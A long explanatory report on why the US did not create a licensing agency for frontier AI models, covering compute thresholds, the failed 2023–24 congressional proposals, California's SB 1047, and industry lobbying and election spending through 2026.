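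Outsiders had also begun to check the companies' work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions and shared a draft of an internal review. Much of the evidence was not public, so other researchers could not repeat the assessment. Illinois has since passed a law that requires annual outside audits of the largest models, according to Beier and MacCarthy.

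None of this yet gave governments a test for granting or refusing a license. Anthropic conceded in its own framework in June 2026 that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation the same month, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the plan's measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions mostly still had to be built. The models also kept changing. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a 2026 commentary, defended Anthropic's decision to release that model but warned that the company's process for making such decisions was "breaking down" as its models improved.

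The objection was largely correct in 2023 and weaker, though still relevant, by 2026. By then, an agency could have required serious tests and learned something from the results, but it would still have had trouble defending in court a decision to refuse a license in a borderline case.

### Thresholds

The usual figure for a compute threshold was 10^26 operations, which the Biden administration used in its 2023 reporting rule.

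Guha and colleagues predicted that such a threshold would miss the models it was meant to cover as small models caught up with large ones. Their evidence was thin at the time. They cited a startup's claim to have matched GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, about 160 times more efficiently.

Much stronger evidence arrived on December 4, 2026. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this count includes the later stages of training. A law that required licenses only above 10^26 operations would have let Anthropic release most of its 2026 models without a license.

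Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside regulation because of the threshold. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI systems took over more of the research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

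Anthropic's very largest models may still have crossed the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, thought they probably had. He supposed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and guessed that methods discovered in 2026 could produce the same capability with a third as much computing. A model equal to Fable 5.0 would then need about 10^26 operations and could fall just under the threshold. His numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how one round of better algorithms can bring an equally capable model below a fixed threshold.

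Lowering the threshold would fix the problem only temporarily. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations since June 2026, and McCandlish said this would probably affect his own company more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently. But if efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, just above the new threshold, and about 3.7 × 10^24 in three, well below it. Each reduction would also cover more ordinary models as computing got cheaper, and Guha and colleagues feared that the volume could overwhelm a licensing agency.

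A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, as Altman said in 2023, but it would again depend on good tests, which are scarce. Developers also could not know before training whether the finished model would need a license. Kaplan discussed another measure, the model's "loss", as a possible way for companies to pace their own progress. Loss tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On its own, it would be a poor basis for licensing because it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

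How much these errors matter depends on what developers must do when a model crosses the threshold. If they only have to run tests and report the results, covering a harmless model by mistake wastes some staff time. If they have to wait months for a license, the same mistake could make a company lose its lead. Missing a dangerous model is serious in both cases, and by 2026 a rule based only on compute would have missed many of the models regulators most wanted to see.

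### Which objections applied to any agency

Only the argument for relying on existing regulators ruled out a new agency, and not everyone who made it went that far. R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) rejected a Department of AI and recommended that Congress rely first on the 434 existing federal departments, but it would have let Congress study licensing and use it as a last resort. Google argued against a single regulator for every use of AI, which has little force against a small agency that covers only frontier models.

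Capture is a risk for any regulator, including the ones Google preferred. Good design can reduce the risk but probably cannot remove it. The burden on startups depends on the threshold for requiring a license, and the burden on open-weight developers depends on whether a license requires them to be able to recall a model.

The objection to compute thresholds was only about how licensing should be designed. Beier and MacCarthy called the thresholds arbitrary but still wanted a license for every frontier model. Under their proposal, independent auditors would test the models against standards from NIST or a similar body, and an audit would count as approved if the government did not act on it in time. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* also criticized Altman for limiting licenses to efforts above a certain scale, because this would leave too much AI without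 effective oversight.

The lack of tests was a good reason not to start refusing licenses in 2023, but it was also a reason to put somebody in charge of developing tests. Guha and colleagues themselves suggested supervised trials of new products before any licensing began, and thought developers could register their tests and report how they had run them. Anthropic's framework also allows for a light system at first and stronger powers once evaluators are ready. Until it had those powers, however, such an agency could find that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release.

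## Why did Congress pass no agency bill in 2023 and 2024?

No committee of either chamber voted on a bill to license frontier models during the 118th Congress, which sat from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025. The closest bill that a committee approved would have given a legal basis to a small government testing institute, which could not make companies do anything. The full Senate never voted on that bill.

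### The votes available

Democrats and the independents who caucused with them held 51 of the Senate's 100 seats. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes, so an agency bill would have needed at least nine Republicans even if all 51 had supported it.

By the end of 2024, four Republican senators had backed some kind of federal licensing plan: Josh Hawley, Lindsey Graham, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas. They did not all back the same plan, and Graham's was for large internet platforms, not AI models. Even if all four had joined every Democrat in voting for one bill, it would have had 55 votes, five short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

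Voters had elected 222 Republicans and 213 Democrats to the House. A simple majority can pass a bill there, but the majority party's leaders choose which bills get a vote. Members can force a vote without the leaders' support if 218 members sign a petition, which would have taken all the Democrats and five Republicans. Three of the eight original sponsors of the National AI Commission Act were Republicans, according to Covington.

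These numbers cannot have directly stopped an agency bill, because none got far enough to face a filibuster. But they may have discouraged senators from writing one, since a senator who expects a bill to fall several votes short has less reason to spend months drafting it.

### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was the Senate majority leader and so had more say than anyone over what the Senate voted on. In June 2023 he announced a plan called SAFE Innovation, working with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Its five principles were security, accountability, democratic foundations, explainability and innovation. A regulator could have served most of them, but Schumer did not propose one.

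He also argued that ordinary committee hearings would not teach senators enough about AI, so he would first hold closed "AI Insight Forums" with outside experts. Covington noted at the time that he had set no fixed timeline but expected to draft legislation within a few months.

The first forum, on September 13, 2023, drew more than 60 senators. The guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, which was a much easier question than whether Congress should create an agency.

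Schumer's guests disagreed about how to regulate AI. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Musk thought a new agency was likely, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licenses that other companies favored. Schumer called the agency "one of the biggest questions we have to answer". He told reporters that opinions also differed on the Blumenthal–Hawley plan, according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). The Hill reported that the guests also disagreed about which agency should be responsible for AI.

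Support for an AI agency depended partly on whom senators consulted. In July, Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Hawley asked what Congress should do soon, all three broadly agreed that it should set up a federal AI agency, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Schumer invited a wider range of interests to his forums, including companies that did not want an agency. Hawley skipped the first forum, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech". The forums gave Schumer a more accurate picture of the opposition but no proposal.

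Senators' interest then fell sharply. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the attendees of each of the nine sessions. At the sixth, on privacy and liability, Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argued for an expert regulator for digital platforms. The eighth, on December 6, covered catastrophic risks and was probably the most natural place to discuss licensing frontier models. Regulatory bodies did come up there, but apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any of the session, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

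Schumer began that session by asking each of the 17 guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe. Several said zero, and Russell, who was there, said that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, said the purpose was to consider "what guardrails, if any" Congress should adopt. According to the hosts' official summary, which does not mention a regulator, participants mostly agreed that more research and collaboration were needed.

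The ninth forum, on national security, took place the same day. Afterward Rounds told the press it was time for the committees "to actually step in". Six months after Schumer's speech, the work was back with the committees he had wanted to supplement.

### The April framework and the May roadmap

On April 16, 2024, Senators Romney, Moran, Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat) and Angus King (a Maine independent) sent Schumer's group the most specific licensing plan that any member of Congress had yet published. The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) released it as a letter with a framework attached.

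The framework covered only future models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only if they were general-purpose or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. Developers would have to notify an overseer before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. The overseer would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against helping someone make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Licenses would be tiered, so a low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one could be released only to vetted customers.

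Romney and his colleagues set a threshold, exempted existing models and dropped subjects such as jobs and copyright, which avoided some of the problems the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had faced. But they left the choice of overseer open, listing four candidates: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee drawn from several agencies. They also described their letter as an attempt to start a dialogue.

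Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published their conclusions a month later, on May 15, as the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. The group wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights law to apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. It supported funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a testing office in the Commerce Department, but did not propose a new regulator or a licensing requirement.

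The roadmap came closest to licensing in its chapter on risk, where the Senate AI Working Group urged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards. The group also encouraged committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when the law should require testing before release. The senators thus left open whether testing should ever be compulsory, a year after Altman had asked them to require it. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024) notes that the group did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law like Europe's.

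Krishna praised the roadmap, but most advocacy groups did not. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their reactions. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". Many of the other critics were more upset about discrimination and civil rights than about the lack of a licensing agency. This made it even harder to build support for one, because people who agreed that Congress should regulate AI wanted it to regulate different things.

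### The House task force

The House started later, in February 2024, when its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and its Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed a 24-member task force, split evenly between the parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, led it with Ted Lieu, who had sponsored the National AI Commission Act the year before.

The task force, the House's one bipartisan body on AI, published its report on December 17, 2024, with less than three weeks of the Congress left. It recommended that Congress proceed incrementally. It also recommended relying on the agencies that already regulated each sector, the approach Google and IBM had favored in 2023. Its dozens of recommendations, on subjects from farming to data privacy, did not include a licensing agency.

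### How far each bill got

| Proposal | Published | Furthest stage by January 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bennet–Welch platform commission | May 2023 | Introduced in the Senate; no committee vote |
| National AI Commission Act | June 2023 | Introduced in the House; no committee vote |
| Warren–Graham platform commission | July 2023 | Introduced in the Senate; no committee vote |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Never introduced as a licensing bill |
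| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | April 2024 | Introduced as a bill on December 19, 2024; no committee vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (no regulator) | April 2024 | Approved by committee; no floor vote |

Blumenthal and Hawley did not produce their promised bill in that Congress. Romney's group took eight months to produce one. By then it had chosen an overseer, an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan). The bill's text, *S. 5616* (U.S. Senate, 2024), shows that the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it. The bill lapsed 15 days later, as all unfinished bills do when a Congress ends, and Romney was retiring.

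### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The US AI Safety Institute was the only federal body whose main job was to test frontier models. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, so a later president could close it just as easily. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have written the institute into law.

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill with Young in April 2024. Its other sponsors included two more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. The bill placed few demands on AI companies. The institute would develop tests and voluntary standards, and would work with the national laboratories to evaluate models. It would not issue licenses, and companies could decline to take part. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, according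 to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to take up the bill in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). It took up the bill on July 31 at a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. The committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the members approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no count of the votes for and against.

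Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, firmly opposed the bill. According to MeriTalk, he said it "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and large technology companies. He also got language into the bill against what he saw as left-wing ideas in AI policy. Transformer reported that one amendment would have stopped agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". Civil rights groups had just criticized the Senate roadmap for neglecting bias, so the added language probably made the bill less attractive to some Democrats too.

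With the August recess and an election coming, Congress had little time left. The law firm Mintz therefore thought the bills approved that day were unlikely to pass on their own, and expected Schumer to try to attach AI provisions to legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year (Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024)). In September the House Science Committee approved its own version, which would have created a similar center at NIST but left the word "safety" out of the center's name.

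In November, Republicans won the presidency and the Senate and kept the House. Their platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Cruz was in line to chair the committee, so any Republican who disliked the institute could now wait for the party to take control.

The annual defense bill that Congress passed in December did not give the institute a legal basis. Cantwell reported her bill to the Senate on December 18, twenty weeks after the committee had approved it, according to the timeline in The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). That same day, Donald Trump and Elon Musk opposed a large year-end spending deal, and it collapsed. The much shorter bill that replaced it did not include the institute either.

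A shortage of time is part of the explanation, but the Take It Down Act, which the committee approved on the same day, July 31, got further. That bill, which Cruz wrote with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require websites to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate passed it in December by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Cruz could have blocked Cantwell's bill from passing this way, and he had given every sign that he would. The official record shows no objection and no vote, so the evidence that Republican opposition stopped the bill is circumstantial, but it is stronger than the evidence that a shortage of time alone did.

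### The missing privacy law

Congress had been trying for much longer to pass a general law on data privacy. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill did not get a vote on the House floor, even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House. Lawmakers disagreed over whether it should override stronger state laws, especially California's, and over when people could sue companies.

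Cantwell and a House Republican tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the subject on July 11 but left the bill off the agenda for its July 31 markup, and the bill did not become law.

State laws made the problem harder each year. Once a state had its own privacy law, its representatives wanted to keep it. Just Security noted this in the spring of 2024 and warned that the same could happen with AI legislation. State laws were not yet a large obstacle to a federal AI law in 2023, because few states had passed laws on AI developers.

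Congress also failed to pass a broad privacy law in 2022, though many of the usual explanations for the AI failure do not apply to privacy. The subject was not new, the bill was written, and one party controlled Congress and the White House. This suggests that a broad technology law is unlikely to pass even in good conditions. But the privacy bill won a nearly unanimous committee vote, while no AI licensing bill got a committee vote at all, so something held up the AI proposals earlier in the process.

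### Testing the explanations

A lack of technical staff in Congress may have delayed the first drafts, but it does not explain why a better draft attracted so little support. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of experts that advised members on science, in 1995. The R Street Institute, which opposed a new agency, thought members faced a steep learning curve and noted that they could not agree on a definition of AI. If expertise had been the main obstacle, the proposals should have improved and moved forward as members learned more. The Romney framework was considerably more precise than the Blumenthal–Hawley page, and more than 150 experts had spoken at the forums by then, but the framework moved no further for eight months.

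Divided jurisdiction is another common explanation. Each Senate committee has its own subjects, and AI touches nearly all of them. Schumer's group gave this overlap as a reason for holding the forums, and Covington counted almost three dozen AI hearings in the first ten months of 2023, spread over many committees. If jurisdiction was decisive, we would expect chairs to have fought over an agency bill, or a bill with a supportive chair to have advanced. There is little sign of a fight. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that developed his framework, and Richard Durbin, who had spoken in favor of an agency in May 2023, chaired the full Judiciary Committee, but they had no bill to bring to a vote. Jurisdiction may have made drafting harder, since any agency would have taken over work that other committees supervised, but this is difficult to show.

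Some senators deliberately aimed lower. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, warned in 2023 that "if we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs", meaning nothing. Cruz wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted", and the House task force reached the same view. This preference explains quite well why the roadmap and the task force left out an agency. But small bills did not do much better, which suggests that the size of the proposals was not the main problem. Schumer had made AI in elections one of his highest priorities, and Klobuchar had bipartisan bills on deceptive political ads ready in 2023, but none became law before the 2024 election. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which was about as modest as a bill on frontier models could be, did not pass either.

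The election calendar limited what Congress could finish. Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) reported that time was running short by that July. The House had also lost three weeks in October 2023, when it removed its Speaker and could not agree on a replacement. If lack of time were the obstacle, bills should have cleared committee and then waited for floor votes. That happened to Cantwell's bill, but the agency bills had not reached a committee vote.

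Schumer also gave the committees no agency bill to work on in the almost eleven months between his June 2023 speech and the roadmap. Kak and West accused him of stalling, which implies that he meant this to happen, but there is not much evidence that he did. He had told reporters more than once that legislation was months away. Still, a leader who wanted an agency could have asked Blumenthal for a draft in September 2023 and had most of 2024 to look for votes.

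Party disagreement explains only part of the failure. Democrats did not unite behind one bill, Schumer never endorsed an agency, and each of the two Senate plans to license AI models had at least one Republican author. Republicans were more worried about overregulation, though. Young, who worked closely with Schumer, told Jalonick and O'Brien that he was involved partly to make sure "we don't act more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". A working group that needed his agreement and Rounds's was unlikely to recommend a licensing agency.

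The parties also moved further apart. At a March 2024 House committee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", Republicans attacked Biden's order, and by July their platform promised to repeal it. The small group of Republicans that Graham and Hawley had spoken for in 2023 grew by only two. Democrats might have united if a bill had seemed likely to pass, and more Republicans might have joined if Democrats had offered a narrow one sooner, but neither side tested this with a vote.

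## Did the AI companies turn against the regulation they had asked for?

OpenAI and Microsoft turned against the regulation they had asked for. Both asked for government licenses in May 2023 and spoke against government approval of models in May 2025. Google, Meta and the best-known venture investors had never asked for licenses. Anthropic kept asking for rules, but in 2024 it also helped remove a new AI regulator from a California bill.

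### Altman's second hearing

On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman testified to Congress for the first time since he had proposed a licensing agency. Ted Cruz now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which called the hearing "Winning the AI Race". In an exchange about approval before release, Cruz criticized European regulation, then asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

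"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

Two years earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had wanted licenses for both training and release. He now agreed with Altman and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements".

Cruz's question was loaded, since hardly any witness would defend something "heavy-handed", and Altman soon moved on to data, chips and popular products. Still, he could have said that he had once favored a narrow kind of prior approval and explained whether he still did. He was also less supportive than the other witnesses of a much weaker measure, voluntary standards. When Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

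Altman did not oppose all regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said "some policy is good" but that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. Schatz had begun by saying that he didn't think anybody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style preapproval. If Schatz was right, nobody on that committee still defended licensing. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that Altman had brought up AI safety dozens of times in 2023 and barely touched on it this time.

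### Positions through 2026

OpenAI had signaled the change two months before the hearing. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that AI companies work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI laws in return. Google also asked the White House that month for a federal law that would preempt state laws. Google had already argued against a "Department of AI" in 2023, so its request was not a reversal.

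Meta did not reverse itself either. It endorsed only one federal AI body, the voluntary testing institute in Cantwell's bill. In September 2025 the company set up its own political committee to support state candidates who favored light regulation. Marc Andreessen has opposed licensing throughout.

By 2026 OpenAI was moving back toward oversight. It published its plan for federal regulation in June and also called for an international body. In September, Altman confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed the company's Astra model, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and that he expected close work with government safety institutes to become more important as models improved. His support for testing falls well short of his 2023 proposal, under which the government could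 have refused permission.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored an AI agency in 2023, and the company proposed rules for frontier developers again in June 2026. Its record in between was more mixed, as the California bill shows.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was the closest any American legislature came in those years to creating a regulator for frontier models. Its first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could be expected to perform as well. It would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology.

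Developers would have had to assess a model's dangers before training it, write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. The division would have had its own staff, received the certifications, issued guidance and charged fees to fund its work. Data center operators would have had to check on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Microsoft had suggested in 2023. But the division would not have licensed models, so it could not have blocked a release. Only a court could have done that, at the request of the state attorney general.

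In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic offered to support the bill if he dropped the division and most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred. It thought the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe good rules. It preferred to let developers write their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He dropped the division and the perjury penalty, and left a small board that would update the bill's thresholds and issue rules for audits. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain.

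OpenAI opposed the bill even after these changes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that regulation of frontier models should come from the federal government, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI labs supported it.

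OpenAI's preference for federal rules would have been more persuasive if a federal bill with similar duties had been close to passing. Cantwell's federal bill, which OpenAI had endorsed that summer, was voluntary.

Eight California Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill, including Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored the National AI Commission Act the year before.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection resembles the one that Guha and colleagues made to compute thresholds, and later developments have supported it fairly well.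 But it is a somewhat odd reason for a veto, since a law that misses some dangerous models can still cover others. Newsom didn't cite the companies' opposition, but he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Cruz misdescribed this history at the 2025 hearing. He said SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration". The Frontier Model Division was the part of the bill that most resembled that description, and Wiener had removed it before the final votes.

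### The growth of lobbying

Federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients and subjects every quarter, so counting how many worked on AI is fairly easy, but finding out what they asked for is much harder.

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, has the narrower of the two main counts of organizations lobbying on AI. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported 158 in 2022 and 451 in 2023. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which reprints an OpenSecrets analysis, gives 774 for 2025. It also reports 44% growth in 2024, which implies about 650 organizations that year.

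In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted just over 300 clients in House lobbying filings for 2022 and more than 1,000 for 2025. Their search included data centers and self-driving vehicles.

| Year | Organizations (OpenSecrets) | Lobbyists working on AI (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
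| 2023 | 451 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | About 650 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

These figures count a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year the same as one who works on nothing else, so they don't measure the size of a campaign against an AI agency. The clients with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 included Intuit, which makes tax software, and the list also includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. Few of them would ever have needed a license for a frontier model. Truthout describes military contractors who listed AI alongside missiles and submarines when they lobbied for defense spending.

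Tanglis and O'Grady found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying in 2025, measured by the number of lobbyist-client pairs. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

Lobbying spending by the companies that build frontier models has also risen, mostly since 2024. OpenAI reported only about $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023, the year Altman asked for an agency. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.22 million and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any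 other large technology company. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, including taxes, chips and antitrust.

Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying and wanted more regulation than OpenAI did. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is wrong about Anthropic.

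### The 2026 midterms

Both sides of the industry also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the larger network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would preempt state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

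Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", NPR reported (WYSU, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. But the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC in the second quarter (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), and outsiders cannot easily tell whose money that was.

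*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, most of it before November. More than a quarter went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier model safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without electing an opponent of regulation.

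Elsewhere, most of the candidates both networks backed won their primaries. According to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two primaries still to come, and Public First Action had lost only the Bores race out of 11. The networks' choice of candidates probably explains these records better than their money does. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mainly on safe seats.

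Candidates backed by AI money did badly in contested races. Leading the Future spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent $4.8 million supporting her, and she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the favored side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, although her figures combine AI and cryptocurrency money. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that voters' anger about data centers helped shape important races. It is hard to separate the effect of AI money from that of a bad year for Republicans.

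Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

### Did the money change any votes?

ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success, citing the lack of movement on AI bills. Tanglis and O'Grady went further, writing that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Both arguments rely on the outcome as evidence that lobbying caused it. Lobbying did rise while the agency proposals were failing, but one would also expect a wave of proposals to bring lobbyists to Washington.

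No member of Congress is known to have dropped support for a licensing bill after a company objected, and no federal draft is known to have lost its regulator after a meeting with lobbyists. Either would be better evidence. No committee voted on a licensing bill in 2023 or 2024, so there were no recorded votes to change.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta endorsed Cantwell's bill, which suggests that they had not turned against regulation, but it still failed. Cruz, its main opponent, complained in 2025 that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such measures. He was more opposed to regulation than the companies were, and they could not persuade him.

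Leading the Future was not formed until August 2025, seven months after the first agency proposals had lapsed, so its money cannot explain their failure. According to POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $37 million on lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, about half of it in 2026. Election money may have discouraged members of Congress from writing new bills since August 2025, as the cryptocurrency industry's spending in 2024 was meant to do, but this is hard to confirm because there is no record of bills that were never written.

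The best argument that companies had influence is about these earlier, less visible stages. Henshall reported that companies sounded cooperative in public but tended to push for loose or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. Lobbying totals also leave out some of the companies' access to lawmakers. As O'Brien noted, Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers on the eve of his 2023 testimony, and several told CNBC that he had impressed them. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 and Wiener's amendments, both public, also show that a company could get a regulator removed from a bill. But Wiener wanted allies for a bill that was likely to pass, and supporters of a federal agency never had such a bill.

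### Why OpenAI changed its position

Altman's own explanation was that he had learned more about "how the world works". He also told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Someone who believed that could sincerely decide that licensing would now do more harm than good.

But one of the dangers Altman had named in 2023, AI help with creating biological agents, was getting closer. In April 2025, weeks before the second hearing, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. Altman may have had a good reason to think a license was no longer the right response, but he did not share it with the committee.

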